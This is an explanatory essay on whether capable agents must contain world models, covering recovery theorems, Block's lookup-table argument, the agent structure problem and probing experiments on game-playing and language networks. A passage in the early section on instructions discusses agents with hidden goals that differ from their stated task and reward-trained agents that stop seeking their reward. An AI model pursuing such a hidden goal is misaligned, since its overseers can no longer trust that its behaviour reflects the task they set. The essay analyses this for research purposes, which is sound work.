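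A sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of someone's goals would have to record how much of each purchase was due to this bias. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short.

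A related result holds without the conjecture. If we reverse the reward function in the correct explanation, and also reverse the planner so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward it gets, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. So even if the correct explanation were very simple, we couldn't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants to be happy and plans fairly well from one who wants to be miserable and plans terribly.

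### Instructions, varied goals and assumptions about planning

Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the agent its goals. They point out that, given any two of the goal, the model and the policy, one can work out the third. Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal from the policy and the model, and their theorem recovers the model from the policy and the goal. In general, inferring the goal takes optimal behaviour in several environments, and recovering the model takes several goals, partly because of value equivalence.

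The agent doesn't have to want what its instructions tell it to do. A hidden goal makes the recovered model less accurate only to the extent that it worsens the agent's performance on the stated goal. This matters because, as Levine notes, agents trained to maximise a reward often don't end up seeking that reward, especially in new conditions. Suppose the robot in front of the older machine secretly cares twice as much about winning with the green lamp as with the red one. It then lights the wrong lamp only when that lamp offers at least half of the best possible chance of winning, so its failure rate is at most 0.5 and the original theorem still applies. With ten trials it switches at k = 2, and the estimate is 0.2 instead of 0.3. With 1,000 trials the estimate is about 0.294.

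Watching an agent in varied situations can still help when nobody has given it instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so whoever has the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the two cards. Her call fits both explanations, even though they give her opposite goals and beliefs. We could probably tell which was right if we saw what she did when she knew Bob's hand.

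The diagnostic goals can separate goals from beliefs in the same way. If a robot lights the right lamps for the older machine, they rule out the possibility that it is trying to fail on the basis of a false belief. A robot that was trying to fail would light whichever lamp it thought was less likely to win. To light red at k = 0, it would have to think that ten repairs would probably all fail, which requires a success rate below about 7%. To light green at k = 9, it would have to think that all ten would probably succeed, which requires a success rate above 93%, so no single belief about the rate explains both choices.

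This argument assumes that the robot acts sensibly on its beliefs. Suppose a robot wants to fail, correctly believes that repairs work 30% of the time, and always picks the worst option for its own goal. It would light the right lamps, and no further bets would expose it. The estimate would still match its belief. But another robot might believe that repairs work 15% of the time and double that figure whenever it makes a decision. It would also light the right lamps, and an observer who took the estimate of 0.3 to be its belief would be wrong.

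Requiring the agent to do well by its own model is an assumption about planning, and it limits errors of this kind. At k = 2 the doubling robot lights red, although it believes red wins only 18% of the time and green wins 82%. Its failure rate by its own model is 0.78, so assuming a rate below one half rules this robot out in advance, which nothing in its behaviour justifies.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they are partly about what counts as rational behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being foolish, and these judgements often agree, so people presumably share many normative assumptions. A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. This is too strong, since many human mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weaker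 assumptions will suffice with enough data.

They also suggest looking at how Alice decides. Suppose she is a computer program. One version could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when the estimate is above one half, while another could estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when the estimate is below one half. A reader of the code could tell which version wanted the money, but only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that chance.

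## If a model can be computed from an agent's policy, is it represented inside the agent?

Labels can't establish that part of an agent represents a fact about the world, because a programmer can label any variable "chance of winning" and a trained network has no labels at all. People who claim that a capable agent "has" a world model could also mean any of four things, which the table sets out for the maintenance robot and the older machine, where repairs work 30% of the time.

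| Claim | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|
| The policy determines a model | Anyone who knows which lamp the robot would light for every goal can work out the figure of 30%. |
| The internals carry the information | Anyone with a full copy of the robot's software can work out the same figure. |
| Some part encodes it in usable form | A component holds the figure, and the rest of the robot can draw on it for different tasks. |
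| The agent plans with it | Before acting, the robot uses the figure to work out where a repair attempt would probably lead. |

The recovery theorems prove that the policy determines a model. The robot's software produces its policy, so the software must carry the information in that model. For example, a perfect robot for a machine whose repairs work 30% of the time and a perfect robot for one whose repairs work 60% of the time light different lamps for some goals, so their software must differ somewhere.

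The theorems don't show where in the agent the information about the world is. Richens and colleagues conclude that if an agent is capable and general enough, its activations must encode a world model. This is true of the activations for all the goals taken together, but not of the activations at any one moment. While the robot considers a single bet, its activations only need to determine which lamp it lights. Recovering the 30% figure might require collecting the activations for many different bets, and perhaps no part of the robot ever does that.

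### A machine that only looks things up

The other two claims, about usable form and planning, can't follow from the policy alone. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the classic argument for this, though it is about intelligence rather than world models. Block imagines a team of programmers who go through every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. They pick out the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

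This machine could carry on any hour-long conversation, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so no capacity for behaviour is enough by itself to make a system intelligent.

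A robot could work the same way, with a list that gives the next action for every combination of goal and history. If an engineer copied the entries from a robot that plans, the two robots would have identical policies. Any theorem that starts from the policy would apply equally to both, so it couldn't prove that an agent plans or has a component it could plan with.

Block considers the objection that the list would be far too long. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and a conversation has 100 sentences, the machine needs about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. This doesn't trouble Block, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and even a physically impossible counterexample refutes a claim of that kind.

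One could instead define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in the spirit of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the definition now includes a condition on what happens inside the system. I think he is right about the definition, but conceding this does not weaken the argument here, because someone who wants to know what is inside a real robot can use whatever they know about the size of its memory.

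### How long would the list be?

As Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. Ten repair attempts can produce 1,024 different sequences of success and failure, and an observer can assign each sequence to either the green or the red lamp. Each way of assigning them all is a separate bet, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible bets, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

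A robot that bets well on all of these must therefore work out the answers from something much smaller, rather than look them up. The natural way is to store the success rate, calculate the probability of each order and add up the probabilities for each lamp. One number and a few lines of code would replace 10³⁰⁸ entries. The best reply to the lookup-table objection is that an agent of realistic size must have compressed what it knows if it is competent at enough goals.

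The count exaggerates how much the robot has to know. If the observer divides the orders at random, each lamp nearly always has about an even chance of winning. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 is allowed to light either lamp whenever the worse one wins at least a third of the time, so a robot that always lit the green lamp would fall short on fewer than one in a million of these bets. Block had made a similar point when he suggested that a machine that only had to converse as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things, might manage with relatively few stored conversations and a bag of tricks.

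Still, there are too many exceptions to list. Green is clearly the wrong choice in any bet where the observer gives it only orders with five or more successes, and there are more than 10¹⁹⁰ such bets.

With 100 attempts, it would take about 10³⁰ bits to write down an arbitrary division of the orders, so no robot could read most of the goals at that depth, let alone be competent at them. "Every goal up to depth n" can therefore only mean every goal that someone can state in a reasonable space. There are still far too many of these to store in a table, so the counting argument still works, but it depends on a vaguer condition than the theorem does.

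### The short list that is enough

The theorem's proof doesn't use all these goals, however. By Nayebi's count, it uses only on the order of m|A||S|² diagnostic goals, which is about 200,000 for 20 states, five actions and 100 trials. Each answer is a choice between two options, so the full list takes 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. A lookup table of that size is easy to build, and the counting argument doesn't rule it out.

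But for each transition, the answers in the list are red up to some threshold and green from then on, so we can replace a hundred answers with that threshold. This leaves 2,000 whole numbers, which fit in less than two kilobytes. For a successful repair on the older machine, the threshold is 30, and 30 out of 100 is the success rate. So the lookup table is already a crude copy of the transition table, even though it seemed to do without a model.

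The theorem shows that if an agent succeeds on the diagnostic goals, its policy contains the probabilities, but the agent may only have stored a short list of answers. To find out whether it computes its answers, an observer needs to set goals whose answers it can't have stored, for example by choosing at random from the clear-cut bets after the robot is built. By the counting argument, even a robot with a billion stored answers would have practically no chance of having the right one for any of the chosen bets.

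Success on a few hundred of these bets would be excellent evidence that the robot works out its answers from something compact, but that could be a trick such as "choose the lamp whose orders contain fewer successes." This rule would win many clear-cut bets, and it requires only the knowledge that repairs usually fail. The robot could also use a stranger method, like that of a machine Block describes, which answers as a particular person would by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. That machine has no list of answers, but Block doubts that it is intelligent.

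### How much of the work does the decoder do?

The calculation that turns an agent's choices into probabilities is a *decoder*. For the list of 2,000 thresholds, it only has to divide by 100. Nayebi's version for agents that randomise needs only a little more arithmetic.

Other decoders would do much more. If a robot keeps a raw log of every repair it has attempted, the decoder has to find the relevant entries and count the successes. Now suppose someone has encrypted the log and only the observer has the key. The information is still inside the robot, but it would be odd to call it the robot's model, because nothing in the robot can read it. The doorstop described by Virgo and colleagues is a more extreme case, because the observer can attribute an accurate model of any building to it but has to supply every detail.

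So at some point the model is in the decoder rather than the agent. I don't know of a sharp boundary, but two tests seem useful.

One test is to give the decoder an ignorant agent and see whether it still produces the right model. The interpretation of the doorstop fails this test, while the procedure of Richens and colleagues passes it. They call their algorithm universal because the same one works for every agent and environment that meet their assumptions. It has no data about the environment and nobody adjusts it to fit a particular agent, so the figure of 0.3 can only come from the robot's choices. Researchers have to fit a probe to a particular network, however, and Richens and colleagues point out that this can make it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both.

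The observer has to supply the algorithm with a list of states, because the diagnostic goals mention states such as "faulty, with no engineer present". A robot that understands the goals must be able to make sense of this list, but it may not divide up the world in the same way when nobody is setting it goals.

The other test is whether the agent could do the decoding itself. Finding one threshold out of a hundred by repeatedly halving the range takes about seven bets, so the whole transition table takes about 14,000. A robot that could pose hypothetical bets to itself and remember its answers could build the table and plan with it. The robot from Cifuentes's argument has a list of lamps and chooses everything else by rolling a die. Both robots contain the same information, and the observer's decoder works equally well on both, but in the second robot the list isn't connected to the part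 that chooses where to go. So a simple decoder doesn't show that the information is in a form the agent can use.

### Use and error

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for one thing to represent another, but two requirements are common: the system has to use the representation, and the representation has to be capable of being wrong. Tree rings meet neither requirement. They carry information about the tree's age, but the tree doesn't use that information. And if a tree grows no ring in a drought year, it hasn't misrepresented its age.

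The recovery theorems are of little help in finding false models, because they cover only agents that succeed, and the probabilities recovered from those agents are correct within the bound. To find a false model, an observer has to see an agent fail in a way that a particular false belief would explain. The robot fails this way when it keeps betting on a 60% success rate after someone moves it to the older machine. Levine's pizza drone, whose map has a mistake, is a similar case.

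Virgo and colleagues also allow for mistakes, because an observer may interpret an agent as having a model of an environment other than the one it is in. But they add that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system, so whether their thermostat is mistaken depends on who is interpreting it. They still insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

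The die-rolling robot's list meets both requirements, at least weakly. The robot consults the list whenever someone offers it a bet, and the list becomes wrong if a mechanic overhauls the machine. But the robot uses the list only for betting. If we change the entry for successful repairs from 30 to 60, the robot will bet differently on repairs but will be no more likely to attempt one, because the die still determines whether it does.

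In a robot that plans with a stored transition table, changing the same number would affect its bets, its choice between repairing and fetching an engineer, and its plans for goals it has never been set. Researchers look for this kind of effect when they alter a network's activations and watch what it does. I'd call a record more usable the more such uses it has, and a record could serve a dozen skills even in an agent that never plans.

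### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

Some researchers hope to prove more about what is inside capable agents. A *selection theorem*, Wentworth's term, describes the structure a system must have if it has survived selection for good performance. Nayebi presents the results on betting and memory as selection theorems, and claims in the abstract that strong performance "forces world models". But Nayebi defines a predictive world model as any internal mechanism sufficient to determine or approximate the chances of the tested outcomes, and a lookup table meets that definition. Nayebi also remarks that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. The theorems therefore show that an agent's internals must keep certain facts apart, but they don't establish how the agent organises those facts.

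The *agent structure problem* concerns how the agent organises them. The wiki page *Agent structure problem* describes it as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) describes the behaviour as robustly steering distant parts of the world into a small range of states, and the structure as a world model with a search process that can query it. Wentworth wants these to be distinct modules that each interact with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface, and the die-rolling robot has nothing like this.

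Readers of the post suggested several counterexamples. A nuclear bomb has large and predictable effects on distant objects, but it does the same thing whatever its surroundings. A virus can make people cough all over the world, but only until they become immune. Requiring the steering to be robust and specific to the situation arguably excludes both. Natural selection is a harder case because it has fitted organisms to an enormous range of environments, yet it's difficult to point to a world model or planning process in it.

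One comment on Wentworth's post challenges the idea of separate modules more directly. It describes an agent that gradually improves a plan without ever storing its best model of the world. This agent should end up with the same plan as one that models first and plans afterwards. In a simplified version, the maintenance robot has a log of past repair attempts, of which 30% worked. To decide whether to bet on "at most three successes out of ten", it draws ten attempts from the log at random, putting each one back before the next draw. It adds a vote for the green lamp if at most three of them worked and for the red lamp otherwise, then forgets the draw. About 65% of the votes go to green, so after several hundred rounds the majority is almost certain to be right.

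This robot bets as well as one that stores the figure of 0.3, but no part of it ever holds an estimate of the success rate. The log contains the information, but the robot does its modelling and choosing together. The method is also wasteful, since the robot must go through hundreds of rounds for every bet. The comment suggests it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents have to keep modelling and planning separate. That seems to me more promising than seeking a theorem about all capable agents, because we already know that some inefficient ones don't keep the two separate.

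The forum post *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) tries to state the idea in a form that could be proved. It starts with a class of policies and a class of environments, then discards every policy that performs badly or takes too long to describe. The limit on length removes lookup tables, which grow exponentially with how long the agent runs. The limit can't be too strict, because a ten-line program can't do much. The environments also have to be varied. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy that follows the left-hand wall always gets out without needing a model of the maze.

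The hope is that whatever remains must have at least a certain degree of agent structure, and that this minimum rises as performance approaches the ideal. The post describes this as not yet even a conjecture, because most of the important terms are undefined, including "degree of agent structure". For example, the robot that votes with its log has a short program and bets well, so it might pass the filter, but whether it would count as a counterexample depends entirely on that missing definition.

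### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

Under the heading "No model-free path to general agents", Richens and colleagues argue from their theorem that one can't train an agent to generalise to long-horizon tasks without it learning a world model. They think this removes a key motivation for model-free methods and is a reason to build agents with explicit models. They are much more cautious in their section on limitations, where they leave open whether the agent plans with the model and make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

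These passages are consistent only if "learning a world model" means acquiring the information that a model would contain. Read this way, the conclusion is correct for agents that meet the theorem's condition. To bet well on 1,000 repairs, the robot needs to estimate the success rate to within about 0.02. If it learns from its own attempts, it needs roughly 500 of them to be that accurate, whether or not it has a separate model component. Model-free training therefore doesn't avoid the need for this data.

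But "model-free" describes how an agent is trained, and the theorem doesn't rule out any training method, since it starts with a finished policy. If model-free training produces an agent that meets the condition, the theorem implies that an observer can recover a model from it. Letcher and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they recovered accurate models from agents that had learned only Q-values, although they read those values directly instead of relying on the agents' choices. The original paper's experiment doesn't test this, because its agents had explicit models from the start. Richens and colleagues also propose extracting world models from capable model-free agents to make them safer, which assumes that such agents can exist.

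Engineers may also avoid explicit models for reasons unrelated to how much the agent must learn. When an agent plans with a slightly wrong model, the errors can compound, and searching through possible futures takes time whenever the agent has to act. The theorem doesn't address either problem. Experiments are needed to determine whether an explicit model is worth using, and the answer could easily differ between a board game and a robot arm.

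I also doubt that the theorem explains much about *emergent capabilities*, abilities that a system acquires without specific training. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a set of simple tasks can give an agent enough knowledge of the world to generalise, "in principle", to any task. The die-rolling robot has that much knowledge, because a competent engineer could use its 2,000 thresholds to compute a good policy for any goal in its environment. But the robot doesn't use them this way itself, and would still roll the die if someone gave it a new task, such as fetching a person.

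## What do probes find inside networks that play games or predict text?

Researchers test whether a network stores a fact in a form it can use by training probes on its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and then altering those numbers.

Whether such an experiment bears on the recovery theorems depends partly on whether the network learned to reach goals or, like many of the best-known networks, to predict sequences. It also depends on whether the probe found a record of the present state, a prediction of an action's effects, or a plan.

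### How a probe works

A *linear* probe multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. To read which of the states F, E and R the maintenance robot is in, it computes

P(state | x) = softmax(Wx + b)

where x is the list of activations, W has a row of weights for each state, and b has a constant for each state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

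Suppose the robot's network has two activations, x = (1.5, 0.5). The rows of W are (2, 0) for F, (0, 2) for E and (−2, −2) for R, and b is zero. The scores for F, E and R are then 3, 1 and −4, which give probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. The probe's prediction is therefore F, the state in which the robot is alone with a faulty machine.

To train the probe, researchers run the network on thousands of inputs, label each set of activations with the true state, and adjust W and b, but not the network, until the probabilities fit the labels. They score the probe on new inputs. For categories, the score is usually the share the probe gets right, and for quantities such as latitude it is R², the share of the variation that the probe predicts.

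### Is the knowledge in the network or in the probe?

An accurate probe may have computed much of its answer itself rather than reading it from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything about the input. For example, a probe that could recover every move of a chess game from the activations might learn to reconstruct the board even if the network never learned to.

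Their remedy is a *control task*. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. In the control task, each word got one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags from text, so a probe had to recognise the word and memorise its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

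| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear one on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the meaningless one. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first.

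*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a probe's success at learning random tags is due entirely to the probe. The paper's own method got 74% of these tags right, which made it look like the least selective probe, although another test had suggested the opposite. I think the objection is fair, because random tags are easy to learn when the network clearly represents which word it is reading, and that isn't a fault in the probe.

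A control also has to account for the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will correct that run's answer. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

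Another common check is to probe a copy of the network with random weights. Even an untrained network preserves some information about its input, so only the improvement over this baseline can come from training.

### Changing the activations

Even a selective probe might find information that the network never uses. Suppose the robot fetches an engineer when it is alone and attempts a repair once the engineer has arrived. If it relies on the signal that the probe reads, then adding the weights for E to its activations should make it attempt a repair. The edit changes the activations to (1.5, 2.5) and raises the probe's probability for E to 0.88. We chose the edit to raise this probability, so we have to check whether the robot attempts a repair to learn whether it uses the signal.

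An edit should also leave everything else unchanged. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, score edits on both requirements and combine the scores. They warn that an edit built from a probe may not match how the network encodes the property, so they compute theirs from the network's own output. For claims about learned dynamics, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a higher standard. A single edit must produce the whole sequence of future states that would follow from the altered state, and random or wrongly aimed edits must not.

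Accurate probes don't guarantee that edits will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both text and images. Probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both models. An edit along one direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points on Chameleon-7B, but neither that edit nor a more complex one had a selective effect on BAGEL.

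### Boards inside sequence predictors

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) popularized probing for world models by using Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they trap. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict a legal next move. The model received only the list of squares played, not the state of the board, and it was not rewarded for winning.

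After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% for a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when the same kind of probe was used on an untrained network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was wrong 0.4% of the time.

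Li and colleagues then changed one square in the network's record and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues did equally well by adding a single vector at each layer.

This is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses a state representation, but weaker evidence about how it tracks changes to the board. Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network which discs each move flipped, but they note that it has too few layers to update the board one move at a time through a whole game. In the second half of games, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it also uses other methods to find legal moves.

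In a later retest, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy from seven kinds of language model. *MetaOthello* (2026) reveals more about dynamics because it trains networks on games with different sets of rules. A probe trained on one set of rules could be used to edit a network's record of the board under another set almost as well as a probe trained on that second set. If the same record of the board works under both sets of rules, the rules must be somewhere else in the network.

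Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used 16 million chess games that people had played online instead of random games, and trained a network to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of each square 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. Karvonen then deleted a piece from the network's internal representation of the board. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0%, but it also blurred the representation of other pawns.

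The network also represents the players' skill. A probe distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained version of the network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" vector raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random opening leads the network to predict what weak players would do. If so, its moves without the vector understate how well it can play chess.

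A sequence predictor has to model the players as well as the board, which complicates comparison with the theorems. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) shows that predicting the environment, predicting the agent and predicting both together generally require different information. A small model of the combined behaviour need not contain a full model of the environment. For example, if the robots in a set of logs always fetch an engineer, a network could predict the logs perfectly without learning how often repairs work.

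### Places and beliefs in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map from the Llama-2 models, which learned to predict text. They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City. Linear probes also predicted the year a historical figure died, with an R² of 0.84. Probes with a hidden layer predicted barely better than linear ones.

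A network that stored only which country each place is in could produce much of this result, because the probe could learn where the countries are. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the place's true location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 0.5. This error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but not in the right position, so the network apparently contains geographical information that the probe converts into human coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that track place or time, and altered them as a basic causal test. But a map of cities doesn't predict what any action would do, and they describe such maps as an ingredient of a world model.

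Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, came closer to finding dynamics. They trained small networks to predict symbols from processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps a *belief state*, a list η of the probabilities of each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

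Here T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of each hidden transition together with the symbol x.

One simple process repeats a 0, a 1 and the result of a coin toss. Someone who has seen only "01" knows that the coin toss comes next, followed by a 0. Someone who has seen only "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the fixed one or the coin toss. Both should give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0, but they should have different expectations about the symbols after it. A network that learned only to predict the next symbol could treat the two cases alike.

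To test whether networks do this, Shai and colleagues used a process with 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-symbol prediction. They fitted a linear map from the activations of all layers to the belief states. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the differences in next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. For another process, shuffling which beliefs belonged to which inputs destroyed the pattern, so it wasn't an artifact of the regression.

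To have the right beliefs, a network must have learned the process's transition probabilities in some form. Of the results on sequence predictors, this one seems to me the closest to finding a predictive world model. But these processes have no actions, so the network learns nothing about what an agent could make happen.

### Information about the future and plans

More recently, researchers have studied whether large language models plan, which is harder to establish. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model may contain information about later text only because it helps predict the current word. Suppose a model is writing a rhyming couplet and a probe can already read the last word of the second line. If the model has planned that word, editing its internal representation of the word should change both the ending and the words that lead up to it. According to the paper's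 review of earlier work, the effects of such edits vary with the model and with where researchers make the edit.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) cites studies that found representations of spatial layouts, agents' states and multi-step plans inside agents in grid worlds. The paper itself examines a dissociation between the values that language-model agents represent and the policies they follow.

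In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had already found much firmer evidence of look-ahead outside language models. They studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero. It receives the whole board as input, so they did not need to look for a hidden one. It learned to match the results of a search through possible moves, which puts its training somewhere between predicting a sequence and pursuing a goal. They switched the search off and tested the network on 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not.

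In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by copying in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Replacing the activations for the square where White's second move would land typically cut the odds of the right first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The most important unrelated square had less than a third of this effect on the log-odds scale.

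A probe identified White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although how it does so varies a lot between positions.

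Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the same network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move, but the last layers replaced it with a quieter one. They repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The network still represented the future moves, and they affected its output. A probe could identify White's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

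The late layers seem to have learned to prefer safe play, which is usually sensible but works against sacrifices. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The training objective didn't cause this preference, since the search used in training would have put about 93% of its weight on the right move. An observer who saw only the network's choices in these puzzles would conclude that it hadn't found the winning move.

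### A plan in a model-free agent

The closest match to the agents in the theorems is a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained this agent to solve levels by trial and error. It has no component built to predict, but it does several rounds of internal computation before each move.

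Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". These facts concern the future, so a probe can't copy them from the present board. A powerful enough probe might still work them out by solving the puzzle, so they trained the same kind of probe on the raw board as a baseline. The probes trained on the agent's activations did far better.

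The readings for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, the routes became more accurate, as expected if it were using the time to plan. In some levels, it first marked out a short route, then switched to a longer one because the short one was blocked. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, although their evidence for this is mainly selected examples.

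To test whether the plans affect the agent's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector where the long route began. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
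|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also became readable at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in an agent with a different architecture and in a second game. A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), examines the weights of a similar agent to explain how it extends a plan from one square to the next.

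*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) looks for a world model in another model-free agent, which plays the survival game Crafter. The paper changes one feature of the game's state at a time and records how the agent's estimate of future reward changes. It concludes that the estimate forms a world model after enough training. I find this less convincing than the Sokoban result. A sensible change in the estimate shows that the agent knows a feature is good or bad for it, but because of value equivalence, the change may not show what the agent expects to happen next.

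### Accurate states and inaccurate predictions

When an agent has an explicit model, researchers can check the model's predictions directly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. Each system compresses its observations into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and learns to predict how an action will change that state. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn partly from rewards for one task, while LeWM learns only to predict and later uses its predictions to plan.

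To measure latent rollout consistency, they start the model from one latent state and have it predict many steps ahead. They then compare its prediction with the latent state it computes from what really happened. A perfect model scores 100%. One of the tasks was CartPole, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright. In some versions, the system received an image and the true starting speeds instead of the full state.

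| System and input | Probe's error for speeds | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, full state | 1.2% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and speeds | 1.8% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, full state | 0.7% | 99.9% | 757 |
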